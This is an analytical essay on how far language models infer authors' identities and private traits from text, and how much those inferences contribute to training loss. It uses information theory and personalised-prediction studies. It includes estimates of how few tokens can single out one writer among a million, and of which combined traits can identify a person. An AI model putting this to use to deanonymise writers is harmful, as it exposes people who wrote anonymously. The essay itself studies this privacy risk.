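# How much narrow inferences about authors and private traits contribute to language-model loss

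## Next-token prediction, inferences about authors, and the objection

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text (a word or part of a word), given everything before it. Developers train it on large collections of documents, and as a side effect the model becomes good at inferring who wrote a passage, or at least what sort of person did. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer janus reported one such case. janus gave the GPT-4 base model, which had been trained only to predict text and not tuned to be a chat assistant, a comment by the essayist gwern with the byline removed, and added the words "comment by". The model assigned about 92% probability to the tokens that begin gwern's name.

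The same prompt with a comment by Beth Barnes, a researcher who works on evaluating AI systems, produced a much flatter spread: 7.9% for "adam", 7.6% for a name starting "ev", 6.3% for "Daniel", 5.9% for "Beth" and 2.4% for gwern. The model had given "Beth" only about 0.005% after gwern's comment, so Barnes's own prose raised the probability of her name roughly 1,100-fold. Two comments, both chosen by one person, cannot show how often this works, and gwern is an easy target because he has published so much under that name. But people have since reported similar results with newer models. In 2026, for example, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that 150 words were enough to identify her, a case gwern lists in his *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023).

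Developers did not intend to build this ability, and many people would prefer that models lacked it. Whether anyone could remove it without damaging the rest of the model depends partly on how much it contributes to prediction, and measuring that contribution requires the training loss.

### Loss, bits and perplexity

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model spreads its probability over every token in its vocabulary. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. The overall loss is the average of these values, in bits per token.

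If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their losses are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, for an average loss of 2 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss, here 4, so the model does as well as one that chooses evenly among four options at every step. If a clue about the writer raises the third probability from 1/8 to 1/4, the average loss falls to 1.75 bits and the perplexity to about 3.36, a cut of 16%. A given percentage cut in perplexity always lowers the loss by the same number of bits, whatever the starting perplexity. A 16% cut lowers it by about 0.25 bits per token, and a 1% cut by about 0.0145.

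The average weights all tokens equally, so a token that would reveal an anonymous person's identity counts no more than a comma. In janus's byline test, the GPT-4 base model gave the first token of "gwern" a probability of 84.6%, a loss of 0.24 bits. davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff, gave it 1.3%, a loss of 6.3 bits. The 6-bit gap is large for one token, but it is only 0.5% of the total loss on a 400-token comment at 3 bits per token (round figures, for illustration). The byline test leaves out whatever the model gained on the comment's 400 tokens from having some idea of who was writing, and that gain is much harder to detect.

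### Why good prediction rewards inference

A latent variable is a fact about how a text came about that the text does not state, such as its genre or the writer's age. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene in a bar. A predictor that uses only the last few words no longer has access to the earlier mention of the bar, and may continue with a three-course menu. A better predictor can be described in two ways. In one, words from far back in the document directly affect the next word. In the other, each document has a latent context, fixed before any of its words, that shapes them all. Both descriptions can yield exactly the same predictions, so good prediction alone does not prove that a model internally represents anything like a guess about the context.

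The second description has a simple mathematical form. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use it to explain how models pick up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. With authors in place of their more general "concepts", it reads:

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid \text{text})\; P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, a)$$

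The prediction is a weighted average of what each possible author *a* would write next. The weight on each author is the posterior P(*a* | text), the probability of that author given the text so far.

An example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) shows how the weights change. A commuter complains online about an intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers know the manoeuvre well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of the people on the forum live in Melbourne, and that one in a thousand of their comments about commuting mentions a hook turn, compared with one in a million of everyone else's. Bayes' rule multiplies each group's starting share by its chance of writing the phrase, which gives 0.00001 for Melbourne and about 0.000001 for everywhere else. The posterior probability of Melbourne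 therefore rises from 1% to about 91%.

Suppose next that a Melbourne writer would continue with "tram" 5% of the time, and anybody else 0.1% of the time. The weighted average is 4.6%. A predictor that ignored the clue and left the probability of Melbourne at 1% would assign "tram" 0.15%. If "tram" comes next, the inference reduces the loss by nearly 5 bits. But "tram" comes next only about one time in 22, and the average reduction over all the words that might follow is 0.16 bits. The reduction is zero where people in Melbourne write like everybody else, however confident the inference is.

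Each new clue multiplies the odds again, so the posterior tends to converge on one answer as the text goes on. Xie and colleagues prove a version of this for prompts made of examples. As the examples accumulate, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks towards zero, provided that the right concept's predictions differ enough from the others'. Similarly, a model cannot distinguish two authors who would write the same next words, but telling them apart would not lower its loss.

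*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses a stricter form of the equation, assuming that the earlier text adds nothing once the latent concept is known. That suits a proof about what a network's internal representations can encode. It would be a poor assumption about authors, because someone who knows that gwern is writing still needs the sentence so far to guess its next word. For most tokens, the sentence so far surely provides most of the information needed for the prediction.

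Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used a toy case to test whether a network trained to predict the next token carries a guess about the author or only behaves as if it did. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. The first believes a set of propositions A, the second believes a different set B, and the third believes both sets. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels, and then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal state at the fifth token. The classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on held-out articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that type, which suggests that the network uses the information as well as storing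 it.

The toy case exaggerates the benefit of inferring an author's type, though. If A and B are equal in size and do not overlap, knowing that an author believes only A rules out half of all the propositions and saves one bit on each one. Averaged over the three types of author, the inference can save at most two thirds of a bit per proposition. Real authors' statements do not fall into separate halves like this, and Andreas notes that real models infer their authors' states much less cleanly.

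### Broad and narrow inferences

The author types in the toy encyclopedia are coarse, and each accounts for a third of the corpus. Inferring a coarse latent variable that many texts share is broad inference. The usual examples of such variables are language, genre, topic and register. Xie and colleagues use the short encyclopedia biography as their example. A model that recognises the genre can predict that a nationality will probably follow the name, and that an occupation will probably follow the nationality. Sentiment is another such variable. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. The neuron predicted the reviewers' ratings, which the network was never given, with 92% accuracy. It is hard to imagine a useful model that could not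 make such inferences.

A narrow inference identifies a specific latent variable that concerns few texts or one person. Naming gwern and placing the commuter in Melbourne are both narrow inferences. *Position* (2025) gives occupation and ethnicity as further examples of what models infer from ordinary conversation. It argues that privacy research has focused too heavily on memorised training data, and finds that only 5.8% of the published work it surveyed deals with such indirect inference.

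In the fullest early test, Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer eight attributes of the writers: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. The models' first guess was right up to about 85% of the time. The researchers had labelled the profiles by reading them, with web searches for the hard ones, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers, not with the truth about each person. They also drew the comments from sections of Reddit likely to contain personal details. Both choices are reasonable in a study of privacy risk, but they mean the 85% figure is little evidence of how often ordinary text reveals its author's traits, and the contribution to loss depends on that frequency.

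Some of those attributes are hard to classify as broad or narrow. Sex is like a genre in that it takes few values and each covers a vast number of writers, but the inference is about one person, who may not have wanted to reveal it. It counts as narrow here because of that privacy concern. Classifying sex, age and native language as broad would make the total for narrow inferences smaller.

### The inseparability view and the objection to it

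One could argue from the averaging formula that useful prediction and unwanted inference are one ability, so a developer who wants the first has to accept the second. Training rewards only lower loss, and a sharper posterior over authors lowers the loss. The loss does not distinguish between latent variables that a developer wants the model to infer (this document is a lease) and those the developer would rather it not infer (this writer is depressed).

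*Truesight*, a LessWrong post that proposes a benchmark for inferences about authors, comes close to this position. It calls the writer's identity the strongest predictor of which tokens come next, and suggests that the shortest description of a text probably includes a description of its author. The post offers no measurement for either claim and concedes that most of the evidence on such inferences is anecdotal. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, similarly says that to predict how a forum thread continues, a model has to simulate the participants, with their goals, writing styles and personality traits. Neither text claims that the inferences couldn't be removed later. Showing that they are inseparable from prediction, and not just useful for it, would take a further argument.

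The objection attacks that last step. It grants that a model must recognise languages, genres and topics, and denies that it must recognise gwern. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. Narrow inferences make up a tiny share of the loss.
2. What has a tiny share of the loss can be removed with a tiny rise in the loss.
3. A tiny rise in the loss means a tiny loss of useful ability.

If all three hold, developers could have models that write and reason as well as before but no longer recognise who wrote a text. The ability counts as removed only if the model stops making the inference internally, rather than just leaving its guess out of its output.

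An inference's "share" is roughly how much the loss would rise, as a fraction of the total, if a predictor stopped making that inference but kept all the others. The 0.16 bits in the Melbourne example, at one position in one unusually revealing comment, make a small share plausible. In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* (2025), an essay on sparse autoencoders, which are tools for separating a network's internal activity into features, Gwern suggests a way to measure the effect by making a model treat one author's text as if another had written it and recording how much worse its predictions become. He gives about 0.01 bits per character on social media text as a placeholder, not a measurement. He also expects age, sex, location and name to account for most of the benefit, with the remainder spread over tens of thousands of subtler attributes. If he is right about the remainder, each of those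 attributes could have a negligible share even though their combined share is significant, so anyone who asserts the first premise should specify whether it concerns one inference or all of them together.

The premises are independent. Suppose the first is false, and inferences about authors' traits account for a tenth of the loss. Removing those inferences would make the model noticeably worse at prediction but could still reduce its useful ability only slightly, because few users need a model that can anticipate a stranger's phrasing.

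The second can fail even if the first holds. A share of the loss describes an idealised predictor that gives up one inference and nothing else, but it may be impossible to remove only that inference from a real network. If the network uses the same features to infer that the commuter is in Melbourne and to represent what a hook turn is, removing them will increase the loss by more than the share suggests.

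The third premise can fail even if the other two are true. If one token in a million belongs to the answer of a long multiplication, and a model that can't multiply has 10 bits more loss on each of those tokens, its average loss rises by only 0.00001 bits per token. That is far too little to notice, yet the model completely lacks a useful skill. This example is about arithmetic, not author inference, but the third premise is a general claim about loss and ability, so one counterexample shows that it doesn't always hold.

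Removing narrow inferences creates three separate problems: the rise in average loss, the useful ability lost with it, and the difficulty of the removal itself. The objection addresses only the first two. Even if all its premises are true, it follows only that a good model without narrow inferences could exist. Developers would still have to find a way to produce one.

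## How to define an inference's share of the loss

The objection's first premise assigns a number to one inference's share of the loss. We can't observe that share directly, because a model's loss reflects all its inferences at once. To measure it, we have to compare the model's loss with that of a predictor that lacks the inference, and the result depends on how we specify that predictor.

### The difference between two predictors

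Let P be the full predictor's probabilities at some position in a text, and Q the probabilities of a predictor without the inference. If P is right about how often each token comes next, Q's average extra loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For the Melbourne commuter, this average is 0.16 bits. Q does much worse than P if "tram" comes next, but about 0.07 bits better if any other word does. The average is never negative, so a correct inference helps overall even though it makes the prediction slightly worse on most tokens.

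The loss share of an inference is this divergence, averaged over all positions and all texts, divided by the full predictor's loss. This definition relies on a proof by Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, that any predictor's loss equals the best possible predictor's loss plus the average divergence between the two. A real model is not the best possible predictor, so researchers have to measure its loss on real text with and without the inference and subtract. The inference could even increase the loss, for example if the model guessed age using exaggerated stereotypes about how teenagers write.

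Dividing by the total loss also makes any single inference look small, because part of that loss is randomness that no predictor could remove. Jeon and colleagues call this part the irreducible error. If 2 of a model's 3 bits per token were irreducible, an inference with a 1% share of the total would account for 3% of the part that a better model could still reduce.

### When tokens are independent given the author

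Suppose that one of N equally likely authors, A, writes each text by drawing every token independently from A's own word frequencies. Earlier tokens then help to predict later ones only because they are evidence of who the author is. Nobody writes this way, but the simplification lets us calculate exact answers.

An oracle predictor is given the author's name and uses that author's frequencies throughout. An author-blind predictor uses the average frequencies of all N authors at every position. An inferring predictor starts with the average and moves towards one author's frequencies as the text provides more clues to who wrote it.

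Let d be the number of bits per token that the oracle saves compared with the author-blind predictor. This is the mutual information I(X₁;A), the amount by which the author's name reduces uncertainty about a single token. Over T tokens, the author-blind predictor loses T·d bits to the oracle. The inferring predictor's total loss is the entropy of the whole text, H(X₁…X_T), and the oracle's is the entropy given the author, H(X₁…X_T | A). The difference between those two is the mutual information between the text and its author, so the T·d bits split into two parts:

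$$T d \;=\; \underbrace{T d - I(X_1\ldots X_T;A)}_{\text{inference gain}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(X_1\ldots X_T;A)}_{\text{oracle gain}}$$

The inference gain is how much a predictor lowers its loss by working out the author from the text instead of ignoring the clues. The oracle gain is how much further the loss would fall if the predictor had the author's name at the start. It equals the amount of information the text contains about its author.

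Identifying one author out of N takes log₂ N bits, so a text can reveal at most that much about who wrote it. This limits the oracle gain for each document, whatever its length. The T·d on the left keeps growing with length, so once the oracle gain reaches its limit, all further growth is in the inference gain.

Suppose a text is equally likely to come from either of two authors. One writes "while" three times in four and "whilst" otherwise, and the other does the reverse. Counting only those choices, d is 0.19 bits. On the first choice, the inferring predictor does no better than the author-blind one, because both give each word 50%. After one "whilst", the inferring predictor gives the second author a 75% probability and another "whilst" 62.5%, which saves 0.05 bits on average. The saving per choice rises towards 0.19 bits as the author becomes clear. After 100 choices, the author-blind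 predictor's total loss is 18.9 bits higher than the oracle's on average. The inferring predictor's is at most 1 bit higher, because identifying one of two equally likely authors takes one bit.

### A million authors

Now let N be 1,000,000, so that naming an author takes 19.9 bits. Let d be 0.05 bits per token, an invented figure, and let the full predictor's loss be 3 bits per token. On a text of 1,000 tokens, the full predictor's total loss is 3,000 bits, and the author-blind predictor's loss is 50 bits higher than the oracle's. The oracle gain is at most 19.9 bits, or 0.7% of the full predictor's total loss. The inference gain is therefore at least 30 bits, or about 1%.

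| Length of text (tokens) | T·d (bits) | Oracle gain (bits) | Inference gain (bits) | Inference gain as a share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | at most 5 | at least 0 | between 0 and 1.7% |
| 400 | 20 | at most 19.9 | at least 0.1 | between 0 and 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 50 | at most 19.9 | at least 30 | between 1.0% and 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 500 | at most 19.9 | at least 480 | between 1.6% and 1.7% |

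Even in this simple world, the share depends on the length of the text. As texts get longer, it rises towards d divided by the loss, here 1.7%, because the predictor has more tokens on which to use what it has inferred. The oracle's advantage over the inferring predictor shrinks with length, to below 0.1% of the loss at 10,000 tokens. Someone who trained on short forum comments could therefore measure a very different share from someone who trained on books, even if the authors and their habits were the same.

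The example also assumes that the predictor already knows how each of the million people writes. Jeon and colleagues' main theorem splits the loss on a corpus into the irreducible part, the loss from having to learn what all the documents have in common, and the loss from having to work out what is particular to each one. Learning the authors' habits falls under the second part, and the loss it adds per token shrinks as the corpus grows. The model has to work out who wrote each document separately, which adds at most log₂ N divided by the document's length to the loss per token. Most people have written too little for a model to learn their habits well, so the gain from recognising them would be less than the full d. Traits such as age are different, because a model can learn how sixty-year-olds write without having seen any text by a particular sixty-year-old.

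### How much text it takes to name someone

A share of 1% or 2% sounds like a weak signal, but it is enough to identify people. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the relationship. If a guess about the author is wrong with probability e, the uncertainty that remains after reading the text is at most

$$h(e) + e\,\log_2(N-1)$$

where h(e) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability e. The uncertainty was log₂ N at the start, and T independent tokens can remove at most T·d of it. With a million authors and d at 0.05, being right 99% of the time requires at least 393 tokens, and being right 90% of the time at least 349. Reliable identification therefore needs roughly 400 tokens or more, or about 300 words.

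That figure is a minimum, and how close a predictor can get to it depends on how authors differ. Suppose a style consists of k independent habits, and each token gives a faint, noisy reading of all of them. If both the habits and the noise follow bell curves, a text of T tokens reveals (k/2)·log₂(1 + sT) bits about its author, up to the ceiling, where s is the strength of the signal in each habit. With s set so that d is 0.05, a text reaches 19.9 bits after about 460 tokens if there are 100 habits, and after about 2,100 if there are ten. With only two habits it takes about 28 million tokens, because many of the million people are nearly identical in both habits and only very precise readings can separate them. Identifying authors reliably takes somewhat more tokens than these figures, since some texts reveal less than the average. But with many small habits, a per-token signal worth 1% or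 2% of the loss can be enough to pick one person out of a million from a text of ordinary length.

The logarithm in that formula follows a general pattern. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) shows that the information the past carries about the future grows as the logarithm of the sequence's length whenever a finite number of adjustable quantities describes the source. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) works out the case of a single quantity, the bias of a coin, which could be anything between 0 and 1. After many flips, a good predictor's disadvantage per flip against one that is given the true bias is about 0.72 bits divided by the number of flips so far, and small transformers trained on such sequences came close to the predicted curve. The total disadvantage keeps rising, but very slowly,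 reaching roughly 5 bits after a thousand flips.

The two-habit case also shows that the inference gain can be larger when the author is harder to name. After 1,000 tokens, a text by an author with two habits has revealed only about 5 bits about who wrote it, far too few to name the author, yet the inference gain is about 45 of the 50 available bits. With 100 habits, the text can reveal nearly all of the 19.9 bits, and the inference gain is only about 30. For a given d, each extra bit the text reveals about its author reduces the inference gain by one bit. Most of the predictive benefit comes from traits that are clear after a few tokens, while naming a person requires many more details, each of which may improve prediction very little.

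Length can also make up for a weak signal. If the author's identity accounted for only 0.1% of the loss, or 0.003 bits per token, picking one author out of a million would take at least about 6,600 tokens, or about 17 forum comments of 400 tokens each. Anyone who has posted under one pseudonym for a few months has probably written more than that. So the first premise of the objection could be true and the model could still name people.

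Authors are not equally likely in practice either. A model trained on the internet should assign a higher prior probability to gwern than to someone who has posted twice. If an author's prior probability is 1%, it takes about 6.6 bits of evidence to make them a serious candidate, or around 130 tokens at 0.05 bits each. This helps explain how 150 words could be enough to identify a journalist as widely read as Kelsey Piper.

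### Identification that comes too late

A predictor can use a clue only on the tokens that come after it. Suppose that the 400-token text in the table identifies its author almost perfectly by its last token. The text has then revealed about 19.9 bits of information about its author, and the author-blind predictor's loss is 20 bits higher than the oracle's, so the inference gain is about 0.1 bits out of a total loss of 1,200. The gain is this small because the author becomes nearly certain only when the text is over. That certainty would help only if the same author went on writing or a byline followed, and a byline is only a few tokens.

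Many people would most like to stay anonymous in short texts such as forum comments and chat messages. Naming the author would also contribute least to the loss on these texts, because the name becomes clear only near the end, if at all. A low share on such texts is therefore very weak evidence about whether the model can identify who wrote them.

### Other baselines give other numbers

Gwern's *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes a test that fixes the model's belief on the wrong author, instead of comparing the model with an author-blind predictor. In the two-author example, a predictor that is certain the "while" author is writing, when it is really the "whilst" author, has a loss 0.79 bits per choice higher than the oracle's. The author-blind predictor's loss is 0.19 bits higher. On average, a wrong belief always raises the loss at least as much as no belief, because the increase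 includes both the effect of lacking the right belief and the effect of holding a false one. The increase is infinite if the assumed author never uses a word that the real author uses. The test would therefore overstate how much the loss rises when the model has no belief about the author.

Comparing with an oracle can also mislead. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained transformers on strings from 32 artificial grammars. Five choices between two sets of rules define each grammar, and half of the training examples began with labels for those choices. The loss on test strings was substantially lower with the labels than without them. The five labels contain 5 bits, so an ideal predictor could gain at most 5 bits per string from seeing them. The strings have between 32 and 243 symbols, so the most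 it could gain is about 0.16 bits per symbol for the shortest strings and 0.02 for the longest.

A real network's gain from the labels can exceed that ceiling. If the network is bad at inferring the grammar from the string, the labels also make up for the clues it missed, for a gain of up to the full T·d when tokens are independent. A large measured oracle gain could therefore mean that the author matters a great deal or that the model is poor at recognising authors, and the gain alone isn't enough to tell which.

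Inferences also overlap, so their separate shares do not add up to their joint share. If a predictor may not infer a writer's country but may still infer the city, its loss does not rise, because the city determines the country. The country's share is therefore zero by the definition above. If two traits give exactly the same information about the next word, each has a share of zero while the other is available, but removing both raises the loss by the full value of that information. Other traits help only in combination, and their separate shares add up to more than their joint share.

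### Keeping a coarse posterior

A sensible objector would not ask for a predictor that ignores everything about the author. Riechers and colleagues describe a natural hierarchy in what a model works out about a text: language, then genre, then author, then attitude. The objector can keep the upper levels and drop the rest. Let C be a coarse description of the author and the text, such as genre, dialect and topic, so that each value of C covers a group of authors. The coarse-posterior predictor is:

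$$Q(\text{next}\mid\text{text}) = \sum_{c} P(c\mid\text{text}) \sum_{a} P(a\mid c)\; P(\text{next}\mid\text{text},a)$$

The text changes the weights of the groups, but the relative weights of the authors within each group stay at their starting values. A legal contract would still move the predictor towards lawyers, but its phrasing would not favour any one lawyer over the others.

The increase in loss from removing this inference depends on how much the author's identity adds about later tokens beyond C and the rest of the text. It excludes whatever the full predictor has not yet inferred, because removing an inference the predictor has not made doesn't raise the loss. With independent tokens and a clear group, the increase per token approaches I(X₁;A | C), the part of d that C does not supply.

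Suppose C divides the million authors into 1,000 groups of 1,000, and the group accounts for 0.04 of the 0.05 bits per token. Dropping the finer posterior then raises the loss by at most 0.01 bits per token, a share of 0.3%, compared with 1.0% to 1.7% for the fully author-blind predictor at 1,000 tokens. The split between 0.04 and 0.01 is invented, but a split like it is plausible because coarse traits affect more words than personal quirks do. The first premise works much better as a claim about the finer posterior than about author inference in general.

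The coarse posterior also does not reduce the full predictor's ability to name people. Picking one author out of 1,000 takes another 10 bits, which at 0.01 bits per token requires at least 1,000 tokens. So an inference that accounts for at most 0.3% of the loss could still identify the author within a fairly short essay. If the objector's aim is to prevent identification, the finer posterior is worth removing even though it contributes little to the loss.

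It is harder to decide how much detail C should include. Ten bits of C narrow a million people down to about a thousand. If every value were equally common and the traits were unrelated, sex would add 1 bit, an age band out of six 2.6 bits, a town out of 1,000 another 10, and an occupation out of 100 another 6.6. The total is 20.2 bits, more than enough to single out one person in a million, although no single trait identifies anyone and each could arguably count as coarse. An objector who wants the coarse predictor to protect anonymity therefore has to limit the total detail in C, not just leave out names.

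The hierarchy does not form a neat tree either. Riechers and colleagues place attitude below the author, since one person can write both a delighted review and a furious one. But millions of writers also express anger, and it changes word choice in similar ways for many of them. Cutting the tree just above the author would remove the inference of sentiment as well as names, which few objectors want. A workable C has to list the inferences to keep, and the loss share depends on that list.

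### Where independence fails for real text

Tokens in real text depend on one another in ways that have nothing to do with who is writing. For example, "Thank" makes "you" likely for nearly every author. An author-blind predictor for real text has to keep these dependencies. The averaging formula suggests doing this by keeping each author's prediction conditioned on the earlier text, but replacing the posterior P(*a* | text) with the starting probability P(*a*).

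This formula depends on what each author would write next after a text they might never have written. If the passage so far is in Portuguese, the formula gives most of the weight to people who don't know Portuguese, and there is no sensible way to say what their next word would be. The coarse-posterior predictor largely avoids this problem because it averages over authors who could plausibly have produced the passage. It is therefore the better-defined baseline, as well as the objector's best one.

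Repetition raises another difficulty, because a model can predict a repeated word by copying it, without inferring its source. Riechers and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences of filler words from two imaginary books, one about Mr Dursley and one about Mr Wonka. The first time "Mr." appears, the loss on the name after it is 1 bit. After that, the network predicts the right name with high confidence, because the first name identifies the book. A source-blind predictor would have a loss of 1 bit every time. The network uses an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it, so it could succeed without representing anything like a book.

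Real authors repeat themselves too, and someone who has written "whilst" once will probably write it again. If the author-blind predictor can copy earlier words, it captures part of the gain that the simple case attributed to inference, and the author's share shrinks. If it can't copy, the share also includes the benefit of knowing which names and terms the text has already used, which has little to do with the author. The definition therefore has to specify whether copying is allowed, and either choice is defensible.

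The minimum of 400 tokens also depends on the assumption that clues are independent. In real text, many clues are redundant, and the tenth mention of a tram reveals much less about the writer than the first. Identification would therefore take more tokens. Other clues exist only in combinations of words, and these can make identification take far fewer. "I am the only vet on the island" may identify its author in eight words, although none of them is revealing by itself. The oracle gain still cannot exceed log₂ N bits, because Jeon and colleagues derive that gain without assuming independence.

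We can use that ceiling to test how much of the help from earlier text could come from recognising the author. If tokens were independent given the author, the first half of a text could help predict the second half only by identifying who was writing, so the two halves could share at most 19.9 bits in the example, whatever their length. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) estimated the shared information by using Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to score the second half of a passage with and without the first half. On Wikipedia and on books from before 1919, the estimate grew as a power of the length across thousands of tokens, with no sign of a ceiling.

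Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, put the exponents from that work between about 0.57 and 0.76, so doubling the length increases the shared information by roughly 50% to 70%. They also measured long documents with four open models and found the same kind of growth at every length they tried. Each doubling of the context lowered the loss further, though by less each time. In the independent case, a doubling that comes after the author is clear would not lower the loss at all. The models' probabilities only approximate the true ones, and Lufkin and colleagues warn that their main estimate need not equal or bound the true shared information. Still, an error in the estimate would have to grow steadily with length to produce this pattern.

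Mathematicians call this growth Hilberg's hypothesis, and *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) describes it as a plausible candidate for a universal law of language. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) contrasts it with sources that have a fixed number of parameters, where the shared information grows only as a logarithm. So picking an author from a short list, or estimating a few adjustable habits, can't fully account for what earlier text contributes, though inference about a more varied source still could. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) describes artificial sources in which the shared information grows as a power of the length, and most of it comes from working out which of an unlimited variety of sources produced the text. In real documents, the counterpart might be everything the author knows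 and refers back to, which is far more than 20 bits and is not what people mean by the author's identity.

Nobody can therefore measure the inference gain by watching the loss fall over the course of a text, because the fall also reflects topic, plot, repeated names and much else. The change in loss is hard to interpret even in artificial strings. Without labels, the average loss in the grammar experiment by Higuchi and colleagues fell from 0.92 at the start of a string to 0.72 at position 10, then rose to 0.75 at position 25. More text cannot make an ideal predictor worse at recognising the grammar, so the rise must come from symbols being harder to predict at some positions than at others. To isolate the author's contribution, an experiment has to change what a model can infer about the author while keeping the rest of the text the same.

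## How much knowing the author improves prediction

Research on personalised text prediction, such as the suggestions in an email program, comes closest to measuring the objection's first premise. In these experiments, researchers gave a model information about who was writing and recorded how far its perplexity fell. They wanted to help people type, not to measure a privacy risk, and most of them used models that are tiny by present standards.

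These experiments give the model the author's identity, so they measure something closer to the oracle gain than to the inference gain. The distinction matters less on short texts, because twenty words of a comment give a predictor little information about who wrote them. If tokens are independent, knowing the author saves close to d per token on a very short text, and d is the most that inference can save per token on a long one. A figure from short posts is therefore a rough guide to the inference gain on long documents by the same people, though it will be too high if the network fails to use clues that a better one would use.

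The percentages below divide the saving by the loss of the better-informed model.

### Personal vocabularies

In *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings* (2020), Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues studied the 100 most active users in a Reddit dataset, each with at least 49,000 posts. Language models represent each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. The researchers learned one shared set of embeddings and a private set for each user. The words nearest to "health" included "insurance" and "reform" for one user, and "professional" and "mental" for another. They then trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on a sample of posts from all 100 users, either with the shared embeddings alone or with the writer's private ones added.

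The private embeddings cut perplexity from 65.53 to 62.43, or 4.7%. This lowers the loss by 0.07 bits per word out of about 6, or 1.2%. Part of the improvement came from giving the network a larger input, because doubling the size of the shared embeddings reduced perplexity to 64.21 without any personal information. Against that fairer baseline, the reduction in loss is 0.04 bits per word, or 0.7%. That figure may still be slightly too high, since Welch and colleagues trained the embeddings on all the available posts, apparently including the ones they later used for testing.

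A simpler method used one vector per user instead of a private embedding for every word. Its perplexity was 66.70, slightly worse than with no personal information. An ideal predictor can't do worse when given the author's identity, since it could ignore that information. The result therefore reflects how badly this network used the vector, and a small gain in any one experiment isn't necessarily the true value of the information.

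The gain was about 0.08 bits per noun, 0.10 per punctuation mark, and under 0.02 per determiner, such as "the". Knowing what a person likes to discuss may explain most of the gain on nouns, but it explains the gain on punctuation less easily. Welch and colleagues say that their embeddings may capture topic as well as style.

A Microsoft team used a cruder method on many more people. Shao, Mantravadi and colleagues (2020), in *Examination and Extension of Strategies for Improving Personalized Language Modeling via Interpolation*, trained one recurrent network on 10 billion words of Reddit comments. For each of 3,265 other users, they also built a small model that counts which words tend to follow which pairs of words in that user's own comments. The final prediction mixes the two:

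$$P = \alpha\,P_{\text{personal}} + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{global}}$$

Suppose α is 0.1, and the personal model gives the next word a probability of 20% where the global one gives it 1%. The mixture gives it 2.9%, which lowers the loss by 1.5 bits. When the personal model gives the next word almost no probability, the mixture raises the loss by 0.15 bits. In this example, the personal model has to help on about one word in eleven to offset the words where it raises the loss, so a small average gain can include large gains on a few characteristic phrases.

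Perplexity fell by an average of 2.5% to 2.7% when α was the same for every user. When Shao and colleagues lowered α for users who wrote many words outside the models' 50,000-word vocabulary, the average fall was 5.2%, or about 0.08 bits per word, and 80% of users benefited. Choosing the best possible α for each user increased the average fall to only 6.1%. A reduction of 0.08 bits would be about 1.3% of a loss of 6 bits per word, which is similar to the loss in the Welch experiment.

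The scoring probably understates the gain. The researchers gave every word outside the vocabulary the same fixed probability, so personal information could not improve the prediction of those words, which made up more than a quarter of the text for most users. Many of these words are likely to be personal, such as nicknames, jargon and habitual misspellings.

### Models that read the author's earlier messages

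Much larger gains come from giving a model the author's earlier writing. *Human Language Modeling* (Soni, Matero and colleagues, 2022) introduced HaRT, a model built from the smallest version of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. HaRT processes a person's messages in the order they were posted, in blocks of 1,024 tokens. After each block it updates a vector, the user state, which influences how it processes the next block. Within a block, it can also use the earlier messages directly.

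Soni and colleagues trained HaRT on messages from 96,000 Facebook and Twitter users and tested it on 2,000 other people. They also trained ordinary GPT-2 on the same corpus, one message at a time. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 48.51 and HaRT 26.11, which is over 46% lower. HaRT's loss was 4.71 bits per token and GPT-2's was 5.60, a difference of 0.89 bits, or 19% of HaRT's loss. HaRT improved a lot when its history grew from two blocks to four, and less from four to eight. The versions with less history also trained on less text, which may account for some of that trend.

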